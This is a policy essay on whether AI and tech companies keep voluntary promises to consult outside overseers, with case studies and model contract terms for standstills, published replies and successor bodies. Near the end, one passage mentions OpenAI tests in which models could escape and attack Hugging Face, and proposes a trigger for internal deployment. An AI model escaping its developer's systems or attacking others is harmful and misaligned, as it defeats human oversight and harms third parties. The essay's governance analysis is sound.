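P&O Ferries at least faced a statutory penalty for bypassing its unions. Most of the bodies that technology companies promise to consult have no such legal backing. They can test, advise, object and sometimes publish, but the company decides. Five of them have a public record: a safety board that Microsoft shared with OpenAI, an ethics board at the police supplier Axon, Meta's Oversight Board, and the British and American government testers. Axon's and Meta's boards dealt with police equipment and social media posts, not advanced AI models, but their disagreements with their companies are the best documented.

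### The test in India

In 2021, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models. Microsoft explained in a paper for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and that a model which crossed one went to the board before its first release. Staff gave the board detailed records of the risks they had found and what they had done about them. Several models, including GPT-4, had gone through this review.

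The board belonged to two companies that both wanted to sell the models, so it was less independent than a government institute or an outside evaluator. Still, each company could in principle use it to check the other.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine on users in India. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, later said that some OpenAI employees believed it contained the then-unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, according to the NZ Herald. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied his account when it appeared in June 2024. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which summarises an investigation by The New Yorker, says Microsoft later confirmed that the test had used GPT-4. The investigation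 also found that OpenAI had advised against the test.

Microsoft's 2023 description of the process may still have been accurate, because the board could have reviewed GPT-4 after people in India had used it but before its official launch. Microsoft might also argue that a limited test is not a "release". That would be the familiar dispute about what triggers a duty to consult, and Microsoft would have the weaker case. Its own paper said that reviews came before a first release "or downstream deployment", and putting a model into a public search engine looks like deployment.

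No penalty is known to have followed. The public learned of the test about eighteen months later, when GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year. In terms of the keep-or-break model, the chance of detection was low and the gain from testing early was immediate. The board may have had a formal right of approval, but it had no chance to refuse because nobody submitted the test to it.

Kokotajlo also said that the company's safety procedures, including this board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. He left OpenAI as a critic. A board that causes few delays is also not necessarily weak. His remark about India is more useful evidence because it concerns a specific event that Microsoft eventually confirmed in part.

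### Axon's drone

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an ethics board in 2018 to advise it on products that use AI. The board was made up of outside academics, civil liberties advocates and people with policing experience. Its members knew that it had no veto.

Axon followed some of the board's early advice. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to use on body cameras, and Axon publicly agreed not to sell it for that purpose. Agreeing was probably easy, since the company had its own doubts about the technology. Axon held back for about six years, until December 2025, when police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing its body cameras that could match faces against a watch list.

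The board's advice on drones was much less welcome. It discussed a plan to arm drones with Tasers for over a year, and in May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial. The trial would have let police use the drone only where it might save them from firing a gun. The members accepted that Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also described the controls that a responsible trial would need, and they began work on a public report. Up to this point Axon had consulted them properly by almost any standard, because the plan was still open and the board understood it and had plenty of time to consider it.

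On 24 May 2022 a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company was developing Taser drones to stop such attacks. The drones would be stationed in schools and linked to live surveillance cameras. The plan was far bigger than the one the board had rejected, and Axon had not put it through the same process. Board members said they begged the company to hold back.

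The board published its objections on the day of the announcement. On 5 June Axon paused the project, and nine of the twelve members resigned at almost the same time. They wrote that the company had failed to embrace the values they had tried to instil. Smith replied that the drone was an idea, not yet a product, and he regretted that the members had left before the company could answer their questions.

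The resignations may not have been what stopped the drone, because many other people had criticised it by then and Axon announced the pause before the members explained their departure in public. It seems clear that the vote alone did not hold the company back for even a month, and that the public row led to a pause within three days. Axon lost most of its board and some of its reputation, but it paid no fine because it had broken no law. It later appointed a new advisory council.

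### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, announced its Oversight Board in 2019 to review its decisions about what people may post. Meta has promised to comply with the Board's rulings on whether to restore or remove particular posts, unless doing so would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's policies, either alongside a ruling or in a separate advisory opinion that Meta has asked for, but Meta need only respond to these recommendations publicly, normally within 60 days.

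The Board's funding gives it more independence than most corporate advisers have. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. It can't take that money back if it dislikes a ruling. But the trust will eventually need more, and Meta decides whether to provide it.

*What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the Board's members, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and over 300 recommendations. By the Board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. This is the best available figure for how often a large technology company follows advice it could reject, and it is higher than a sceptic of advisory oversight would expect.

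The figure should be discounted somewhat, because the Board did the counting and "in part" can describe very different degrees of compliance. The count also gives equal weight to major and minor recommendations. For example, Meta accepted a recommendation to translate its rules into Punjabi, which was presumably easy to do. Some of the changes might also have happened without the Board. But the Board publishes its recommendations and Meta's responses, so outsiders can check many of them individually, which they can't do for advice that an institute gives a developer in confidence.

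In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a video on Facebook, and Meta left it up as newsworthy. In June Meta's Oversight Board ordered the company to remove the video and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but it was free to reject the recommendation and declined to suspend the accounts. The recommendation mattered much more than the ruling, because the video had already been online for months, while a suspension would have kept a head of government off the platform.

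The Board has also depended on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about "cross-check", a system that gave posts by prominent users extra review before Meta removed them. Meta had not mentioned the system when it asked the Board to rule on its suspension of Donald Trump, although it was plainly relevant to him. The Board's binding power gave it no way to discover the system itself, and it learned how much it had missed only after The Wall Street Journal published leaked documents. Meta then asked for an advisory opinion on cross-check and accepted most of the Board's recommendations at least in part.

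In January 2025 Meta made some of its largest policy changes since creating the Board, ending its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosening its rules on hateful speech about groups such as immigrants and transgender people. Meta had not asked the Board for an advisory opinion beforehand, and it did not have to, because it chooses which policy questions to refer. The Board at first welcomed the plan to revise fact-checking, so it might not have advised against the changes. In April, however, it criticised them as hasty and a departure from Meta's normal procedure, and asked the company to assess their effects on human rights.

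Meta therefore kept its promise throughout, obeying the Board's rulings and answering its recommendations, even though it made its most important decision without the Board. The promise constrained Meta tightly on individual posts but loosely on general policy, and a company under political or commercial pressure will naturally act where its promises constrain it least. The known consequence for Meta was some public criticism from the Board, which it funds.

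Yoshino and Lemos argue that AI companies should nevertheless create similar boards, because the problem of restraining powerful private companies is much the same. They partly acknowledge a weakness in this comparison when they note that content moderation differs from AI governance. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a ruling against releasing a model would come too late if the developer had already let anyone download it.

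### The UK AISI and the White House

Britain set up the UK AISI in 2023, and leading developers have since let it test models before release, although no British law requires them to. The arrangement worked well enough that people in Britain came to treat it as settled.

In September 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the UK AI Security Institute and announced that the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, relays a Politico report that the White House, through the Office of the National Cyber Director, had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until the US government had reviewed them. A senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems first, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model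 "because they're American companies".

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, two days before Politico's report. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Opus 5.5 was the second model in a month that Anthropic had not submitted to the institute. The institute can buy access to a model once it is on general sale, but by then it is too late to influence the release. It could not buy access to Mythos 5.1, which did not go on general sale.

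The White House had a reason for wanting to go first. A model that finds security flaws quickly endangers unpatched systems, and the American government may not want foreign agencies to have it before American agencies are ready. The institute could still have given useful advice if the request had only changed the order of testing. But a developer that will not postpone its launch has only a few weeks for outside testing, and an American review that takes up those weeks leaves no time for the British one.

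Britain had an understanding with Anthropic about access, while the White House, as far as the reports show, made only a request. Anthropic appears to have followed the request, most likely because the White House had other ways to hurt it. Stan notes that earlier in the year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. After that, a request from the same government carried a threat, even if no one stated it.

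On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its objection, so American developers could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The White House had reportedly made its request to OpenAI and Anthropic, so the testing of a Google model does not prove that those companies had resumed giving early access.

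NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the reversal and partly credited it to a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and executives could talk. He presumably meant the gathering at Dumfries House. If so, the conversations there may have done more for outside testing than the Principles the event produced.

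Asked how durable the new arrangement was, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", which seems right. Neither developer is known to have faced any consequences for the interruption, except that it added to the pressure some British politicians were already putting on the government to regulate American developers more strictly.

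A British law requiring access might not have prevented the episode. Anthropic would have faced contradictory demands from two governments, and it could have avoided the British one by not offering the model in Britain. But a law would have made the choice harder and more public. Under the voluntary arrangement, Anthropic could leave the institute out, and according to NDTV Profit it gave no explanation when it did.

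### CAISSI: a promise kept to a shrinking overseer

In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda of understanding with the American testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, that let it examine their models directly.

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a more detailed procedure, though a voluntary one. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, explain how it is meant to work:

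1. Government agencies develop a classified method for measuring how capable a model is at cyber attack and defence, and set a threshold.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it more widely.
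4. After that, the order envisages a limited release to "trusted partners" whom the developer and the government choose together.

This settles some of the questions that most promises to consult leave open. The government decides when review applies, so a developer can't avoid it by deciding that a model is not "major", although it can still decline to take part. But "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a developer that allowed five days would still be within it. The law firm's account also mentions no requirement that the developer consider the government's findings or reply to them.

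The order sets no penalty for companies that stay out, but Levi and colleagues expect that these companies may be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts, early help with cyber defence or a place among the trusted partners. Losing these benefits could matter more to a large developer than a modest fine. Officials also have discretion over who receives them, so a company would find it difficult to know in advance what it would lose by refusing.

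According to the law firm's list, the NSA's director must consult officials from the White House, the cyber security agency and the defence department. The list does not include CAISSI, the government's specialist testing centre, so a developer could take part fully in the new procedure without any guarantee that CAISSI would have a say in the result.

CAISSI has meanwhile weakened. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), published on 8 November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.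 There has been no sign since the November report that it has found a permanent head or resumed publication.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics fear this will lead the centre to soften or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. The events in Britain partly support the second view, since developers took the White House's request seriously. But that influence comes from the White House, so the centre's scientists will have it only as long as the White House wants their findings heard. With its publications halted, the centre also cannot show the public what it found if officials overrule it.

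The centre also now has competitors for the role. Trump's Super Intelligence Force coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and reports directly to him and his chief of staff, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The developers are promoting private evaluators. Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing still plays if companies can hire their own testers.

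No developer is reported to have broken a promise to CAISI, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the office more funding and support. But keeping such a promise is less useful than it was in 2024, because a developer can send every model on time to an office that has too few people to study them, no settled leadership and no way to publish a warning. Most discussion of whether voluntary commitments work looks only at what developers do, so it would miss these weaknesses in the office.

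### Sixteen companies and their White House commitments

All of these are single cases. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest attempt to measure whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments. It covers the eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and nine more joined later. The team divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its model to find weaknesses (external "red-teaming"). Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest.

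The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple came last at 13%. Scores were much lower for the commitments closest to consulting an overseer:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Internal red-teaming | 7 |
| External red-teaming | 8 |
| Red-teaming that covered every risk area named in the commitment | 2 |
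| Sharing non-public information with government | 2 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last two. They earned the point for sharing information by signing their memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute, so the score shows only that an agreement existed, not what the institute found or whether either company changed a model as a result.

The study's main limit is that a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company could have shown its models to a government in confidence and still scored zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. This probably affects the scores for external red-teaming less than those for information sharing, because a company that has paid experts to test its model usually wants people to know. Even so, the researchers found no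 adequate public evidence of external red-teaming for half of the companies.

A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything either. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. Both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the White House approached the most careful companies first, and their higher scores reflect practices they already had.

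The commitments were also worded loosely, which made them easy to keep. Companies promised to "work toward" sharing information with governments, which a company might claim to have done after a single meeting. The researchers set a stricter test than the wording required, and this accounts for some of the low scores. Their choice was reasonable, since a test that followed the wording exactly could hardly find a breach.

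### Comparing the record

| Overseer | What it could do | What happened | Known cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment Safety Board (Microsoft and OpenAI) | Review models before release | Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without its clearance | Bad publicity, well over a year later |
| Axon's ethics board | Advise and publish | Axon accepted its advice on face recognition in 2019, then announced a larger version of the drone it had voted against | Nine of twelve members resigned; Axon paused the drone |
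| Meta's Oversight Board | Bind Meta on single posts; advise on policy | Meta obeyed rulings and adopted about 75% of recommendations at least in part, but did not seek its opinion before the changes of January 2025 | Public criticism |
| UK AISI | Test models by agreement | Lost early access to at least one model in September 2026; the US dropped its objection in October | None known |
| CAISSI | Test models by agreement | Developers are not known to have refused; the centre lost its director and stopped publishing | None |

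These five cases can't show how often companies keep such promises, because they are too few and not a fair sample. They became known because something went wrong or because the overseer publishes its work. When an institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it before release, journalists usually have nothing to report, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid either side to mention it. The delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested became public only because its chair had to testify in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Yoshino and Lemos describe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust as working in "near-total opacity", so outsiders cannot tell whether the company's board has consulted it faithfully or hardly at all. Some breaches also stay hidden, as the test in India nearly did. Unreported compliance is probably more common than unreported breaches, because most consultations concern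 matters on which the developer has no strong reason to resist, but nobody has the figures to prove it.

Subject to that caution, companies in these cases more often made the important decision without asking the overseer than rejected its advice outright. Meta's refusal to suspend Hun Sen is a clear example of rejection, and Axon's drone is another if its second plan counts as a version of the first. But Microsoft ran its test, Meta rewrote its policies and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 before the overseer had anything to object to. An overseer in this position needs a way to find out what the company is planning more than it needs a stronger right to be heard.

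The companies also tended to skip consultation when they were in a hurry. Axon was responding to a massacre that was still in the news, and Meta changed its policies two weeks before a new president took office. Their advisers had been useful on less urgent questions, such as face recognition and the treatment of prominent users. This is discouraging for AI oversight because developers are nearly always in a hurry before a major release.

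None of the companies paid a fine or compensation, and only Axon clearly suffered for ignoring its advisers. Its advisory board could speak publicly, and most of the members were willing to resign together. But overseers can resign only once, and the members who left after years of learning about Axon's plans could no longer see new ones.

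## Writing the promise so that it holds

A developer can draft its promise so that it depends less on the overseer's strength. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board it shared with OpenAI had approved the model. If the companies had promised that no member of the public would use a model before the board replied in writing, Microsoft could hardly have argued that a limited test was not a release, though the board would still have lacked the power to stop the test.

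### A wait with a deadline

The most useful term is probably a standstill, which bars the developer from releasing a model until the overseer has replied in writing or a fixed period, say 30 days, has passed. The wait gives even an overseer without legal powers some influence. Few developers would sign without the deadline, which keeps an understaffed overseer from blocking a release by never answering.

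A developer could evade the standstill by calling an early launch a "preview", so the clause should ban any use by people outside the company except named testers. The developer could also start the 30-day period by submitting an incomplete package. OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general guards against this by not counting a notice that omits a material fact. A testing agreement could similarly start the 30 days only when the institute confirms that it has everything on an agreed list. To stop the institute from stalling, the agreement could treat three working days of silence as confirmation.

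The developer might also change the model after handing it over. Small fixes are harmless and are often the reason for testing, but a version with new capabilities should start a new period.

### Reasons and publicity

A standstill makes the developer wait but can't make it consider the overseer's advice. The developer can therefore also promise to give written reasons whenever it departs from that advice. Somebody then has to read the advice closely enough to answer it, and the answer becomes evidence if the overseer turns out to have been right.

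The easiest way to evade the promise is to reply with a stock phrase such as "we carefully considered the feedback". Companies listed in London have long had to follow a corporate governance code or explain why they don't, and many of their explanations have been no more informative than that. A better clause requires the developer to answer each recommendation separately before the release, and the executive who made the decision to sign each answer. Lawyers will still make the answers cautious, but an executive who signs a false one takes a personal risk.

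If the overseer can't punish the developer, it needs at least the right to publish its findings without the developer's permission. A developer can undermine this right by defining nearly everything it shares as confidential. The contract could instead give the developer ten days to mark passages that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, and let the overseer say that it has removed them. The developer should not be able to remove the overseer's conclusion, or the dates on which the overseer received the model and replied.

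A right to publish doesn't help if the overseer is afraid to use it or has orders not to, as may be true of the US testing centre, CAISI. The developer can cover that case by promising to publish the overseer's reply, unless the overseer objects on security grounds.

### Changing the promise, or losing the overseer

These terms do little if the developer can delete them the day before a release. The developer should therefore promise advance public notice of any change, and the notice period must be longer than the standstill. Suppose the standstill lasts 30 days and the notice period 14. A developer that learns on day 10 that the institute's findings are bad can announce a change at once and be free of its promise on day 24. If the notice period were 90 days, the promise would still apply to that model. The clause should also state that no change applies to a model the developer has already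 begun to train.

A developer could still reinterpret the promise without amending it, for example by deciding that fewer of its models are "major". A change to a definition should therefore count as a change to the promise. A record of past changes is useful but does not replace advance notice. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) archives former safety goals, but only after the company has completed or meaningfully modified them.

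The promise should also name a successor in case the overseer closes, changes its name or falls under someone else's control. The words "or any body that takes over its functions" are enough to cover a change of name. The US centre has had three names since 2023. For closure, the developer can list two or three substitutes in order. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) treats redundancy and resistance to single points of failure as requirements of resilient oversight, and a promise that names only one institute has neither. All the other terms, including any penalty, must apply to the successor too.

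Capture is the hardest case because it doesn't happen on a definite date, and a developer that wants to get rid of a strict overseer might claim that it has been captured. It would help to make the trigger something outsiders can observe, such as twelve months without a published evaluation or six months without a permanent head. It would also help if the trigger added a second overseer without removing the first, so that the developer gains nothing by alleging capture.

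Anthropic's plans for its stock market listing include a provision of this kind. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors through a special class of shares. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, if someone not bound by the company's mission obtained those shares, the directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This preserves the purpose but does not create another independent body to check whether the directors serve it.

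### Charters, contracts and money

A developer that puts the promise in its corporate charter can't change it by editing a web page, and the charter can require holders of a special class of shares to approve any amendment. But a founder who controls the votes may be able to amend the charter almost alone, and an overseer that owns no shares generally can't sue to enforce it.

A contract with a separate entity solves the second problem, since the entity can sue. OpenAI used this form for its safety committee's approval right. But the entity is a poor enforcer if the developer appoints its directors and pays its lawyers. It would enforce the promise better if others chose its trustees and it had money the developer couldn't take back, like the money in the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board.

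The developer can also place money in escrow, depositing it with a neutral agent under instructions about who gets it. For example, the agent could hold $20 million and pay it to a fund for independent testing if the developer releases a model during the standstill. This helps an overseer that can't afford to sue or is reluctant to, because the developer has to go to court to get the money back. Paying the overseer directly would be less wise, since the overseer would profit from finding breaches. The instructions must depend on facts the agent can check, such as dates. If they depend on whether the developer "adequately considered" advice, the agent will probably hold the money until a court decides.

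Alternatively, the parties can set a sum in the contract that the developer must pay for each breach, so the overseer does not have to prove a loss. But courts refuse to enforce a sum that amounts to a penalty, and English and American courts use different tests for what counts as one.

The leading English case on penalty clauses is *Cavendish v. Makdessi* (2015). Talal El Makdessi had sold a large stake in a Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. Under the contract, breaking that promise cost him the unpaid instalments of the price and let the buyer take his remaining shares cheaply. The UK Supreme Court upheld these terms, ruling that a term is a penalty only if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in performance. In a companion case, *ParkingEye v. Beavis*, a motorist owed £85 for overstaying a two-hour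 limit in a free car park by nearly an hour. The parking company had lost nothing, but the court upheld the charge because the company had a legitimate interest in making drivers leave.

American courts usually compare agreed damages with the loss. Under section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, the sum must be reasonable in light of the anticipated or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. Suppose an institute would waste $3 million in staff time and computing if the developer skipped a consultation, while the developer would gain $50 million. Agreed damages of $60 million would deter the breach, but they are twenty times the loss, and an American court would probably strike them down. The institute would then have to prove its actual loss and could recover very little.

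The institute would have a better chance in England. Like the parking company, it could argue that it has a legitimate interest in performance apart from its own finances, which is to see dangerous models before their public release. It is uncertain how large a sum that interest would support, because no court has considered such a sum.

The parties could try to avoid the penalty rule by setting a price for early release instead, such as $2 million a day. The English rule applies only to sums due on a breach, although courts look at a term's substance as well as its label. But a developer that pays the price has kept its contract, and the public may reasonably think that it bought its way out of consulting. In the United States, it is probably better to combine a modest agreed sum with a term recognising that money would not be an adequate remedy. Such a term doesn't bind a judge, but Delaware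 courts often give it weight when a party asks them to forbid a breach.

### The directors' objection

Directors may answer that they cannot lawfully give up their judgment by contract. On this argument, if they come to believe that a model should be released tomorrow, perhaps because it would help hospitals resist an ongoing cyber attack, their duty to the company requires them to release it, whatever an earlier board promised.

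Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, gives this objection some support. The board manages the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. In *Paramount v. QVC* (1994), the Delaware Supreme Court said that a contract is invalid to the extent that it requires directors to limit the exercise of their fiduciary duties. In 2024, a Delaware judge invalidated much of an agreement in which the investment bank Moelis had promised to get its founder's consent before making a long list of decisions. The state's supreme court later reversed the ruling because the shareholder who challenged the agreement had sued too late.

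But directors also use their judgment when they make a promise. Companies routinely sign long leases, which limit what later boards can do. Under the United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006, directors do not breach their duty of independent judgment by following an agreement the company has properly made, even if it restricts their future discretion. Delaware's legislature responded to the Moelis ruling by allowing companies to make such agreements with their shareholders. A testing institute is not normally a shareholder, so it may not benefit from the change.

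A promise to consult also restricts directors much less than the Moelis agreement did, since they must only wait 30 days and answer a letter before deciding. The objection is more serious against an approval right or a very long wait. A developer can address the objection by putting the restriction in the charter, where Delaware law allows limits on the board's authority, and by adding a faster procedure for emergencies.

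### How Anthropic changed its pledge

A developer that keeps the power to amend its policy can drop a promise in it, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes the company's 2023 statement that the policy implicitly required it to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its safety procedures. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version that dropped this pledge. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that such pauses would no longer apply if the company believed it had no lead over its competitors.

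Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem: if one developer stops while others carry on with weaker protections, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. The company also blamed slow government action. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the employee who led the rewrite, adds that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. It concedes that people easily got the impression that Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", and that the company was responsible for this.

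The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credits Anthropic with announcing its policy change before breaking the old rule. He still thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this makes future coordination between companies and governments harder. In a second post, he calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" because Anthropic can change it at any time.

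Anthropic's argument is a reasonable case for making a promise conditional, but a weaker excuse for dropping an unconditional one, since the company knew in 2023 that it had competitors and could have written the condition then. The argument also doesn't apply to promises to consult, because a month of outside review delays a developer far less than an indefinite pause. The company seems to have recognized this difference, since it gave its trustees more power over outside review in April 2026, two months after the rewrite.

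The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay when it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model, or when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. Anthropic judges whether either condition is met, so an outsider could hardly prove that a pause had to begin or continue. Anthropic recently paused the general release of its new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*), but no rule is known to have required this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, describes the company's voluntary actions as first steps "which we hope to formalize over time".

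### Anthropic's rules on outside review

Under the version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Outside review of a report is compulsory in two cases:

- The report covers a highly capable model, and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the risk. A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI's contribution to research has roughly doubled the pace of progress. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this threshold "a very high bar".
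- The trustees ask for a review.

The policy is strong on publicity because reviewers may publish what they like, including concerns about Anthropic's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information. The trustees must approve the choice of reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company. The policy is much weaker at making Anthropic wait for the reviewers' comments. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment, but no rule delays a release in the meantime. Because Risk Reports do not accompany each new model, a model may have been on sale for months before a reviewer reads about it.

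The board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk competitors already create. In all other cases, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, decide whether the assessment is adequate and inform the trustees afterwards.

Changes to the policy still need the board's approval "in consultation with" the Trust. The policy does not require the board to wait for the trustees' reply, explain any disagreement or publish their view. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. This matters because five of the policy's nine versions appeared between February and July 2026.

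The Trust's main strength is its power over the board. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trustees can remove the directors they elect, and Yoshino and Lemos report that these directors now hold a majority. The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but they can replace the directors who could. This gives the board a strong reason to listen to the trustees, though replacing directors is a slow and drastic response to a bad amendment.

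The Trust is also less secure than its place in the charter suggests. Trustees serve one-year terms, and a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, though the required majority rises as the Trust gains power. Anthropic defends this override as a safeguard in case an untested structure goes wrong. The company's plans to go public have since given the Trust a rival for control. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) notes that the first draft of the prospectus gave the founders no special share, while a later one gave them 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust.

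Exact terms make breaches easier to identify, but a developer can later loosen them. According to its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024 and found that it had finished a round of tests three days after the policy's three-month limit. If the policy had promised only to test "regularly", nobody could have identified the delay as a breach. Anthropic then extended the limit to six months and concluded that its policies needed more flexibility.

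### Redrafting a loose promise

"We will engage external experts as appropriate" is typical of the promises developers make. Anthropic's policy has a similar sentence, under which it will "usually" seek feedback on its Risk Reports from trusted outsiders. A developer could satisfy the typical version with one phone call to a friendly professor, or decide that no engagement was appropriate. A clause that settles all six parts of a promise to consult might read:

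1. **Trigger.** This clause covers every model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and every model that scores higher than our last release on any test in the attached list. We will publish both figures for each model we release.
2. **Timing.** We will give the UK AISI the model before we announce a release date or promise the model to a customer.
3. **Information.** We will supply the model, our test results, a description of its safeguards and the alternatives to release that we have considered.
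4. **Time to reply.** The institute has 30 days from the day it confirms receipt. Nobody outside the company except named testers will use the model until it replies or the 30 days end.
5. **Consideration.** The executives who decide on the release will read the full reply and discuss it at a meeting with minutes.
6. **Answer.** At least three days before release, we will publish an answer to each recommendation, with reasons for any we reject. The institute may publish its reply and all relevant dates.

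The developer would add the terms on notice of changes and on a successor. If it put the clause in its safety framework, California's attorney general could seek a penalty for a breach.

Suppose the institute confirms receipt on 1 March and the developer opens a paid preview on 20 March, before any reply. The 30 days end on 31 March, so a journalist with the two dates can show that the preview came 11 days early. Other breaches vary in how easy they are to prove:

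| Breach | Evidence | Who could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a covered model | Published computing figure or test scores; the institute's statement that it received nothing | Anyone |
| Releasing too early | Date of receipt and date of release | Anyone |
| Announcing the date first | The announcement and the date of handover | Anyone |
| Promising the model to a customer first | Private contracts and emails | A customer, an auditor or a court |
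| Withholding test results | The list of required material and the developer's internal files | The institute, if it notices; otherwise an auditor or a court |
| Giving no reasons | No published answer three days before release | Anyone, once the institute publishes its reply |
| Ignoring the reply | Minutes and internal emails | An auditor or a court |

An outsider could prove none of these under the original sentence. The redrafted clause need not be especially strict to make them provable. A developer that thinks 30 days is too long could write 15, and a breach would be just as easy to prove.

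A developer could still train a model just below the computing threshold, so the trigger also includes test scores. It could also keep a powerful model in-house indefinitely. The clause would not have covered the OpenAI tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, because the models could escape without any outsider using them. A developer that wants to cover that risk needs a second trigger, such as the first time it lets a model act for long periods on the developer's own systems.

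## Outside parties who can make up for a weak overseer

When a developer ignores an institute's reply or promises a model to a customer too early, the evidence is in minutes, emails and private contracts, which an overseer without legal powers will rarely see. Other people have access to these records or could get it, and some can hurt the developer in ways the overseer cannot. They can make a breach more likely to be detected or more damaging to the developer, even if the overseer stays weak.

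### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". He wanted these teams to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", as quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator with that access could discover a skipped consultation without anyone having to sue first.

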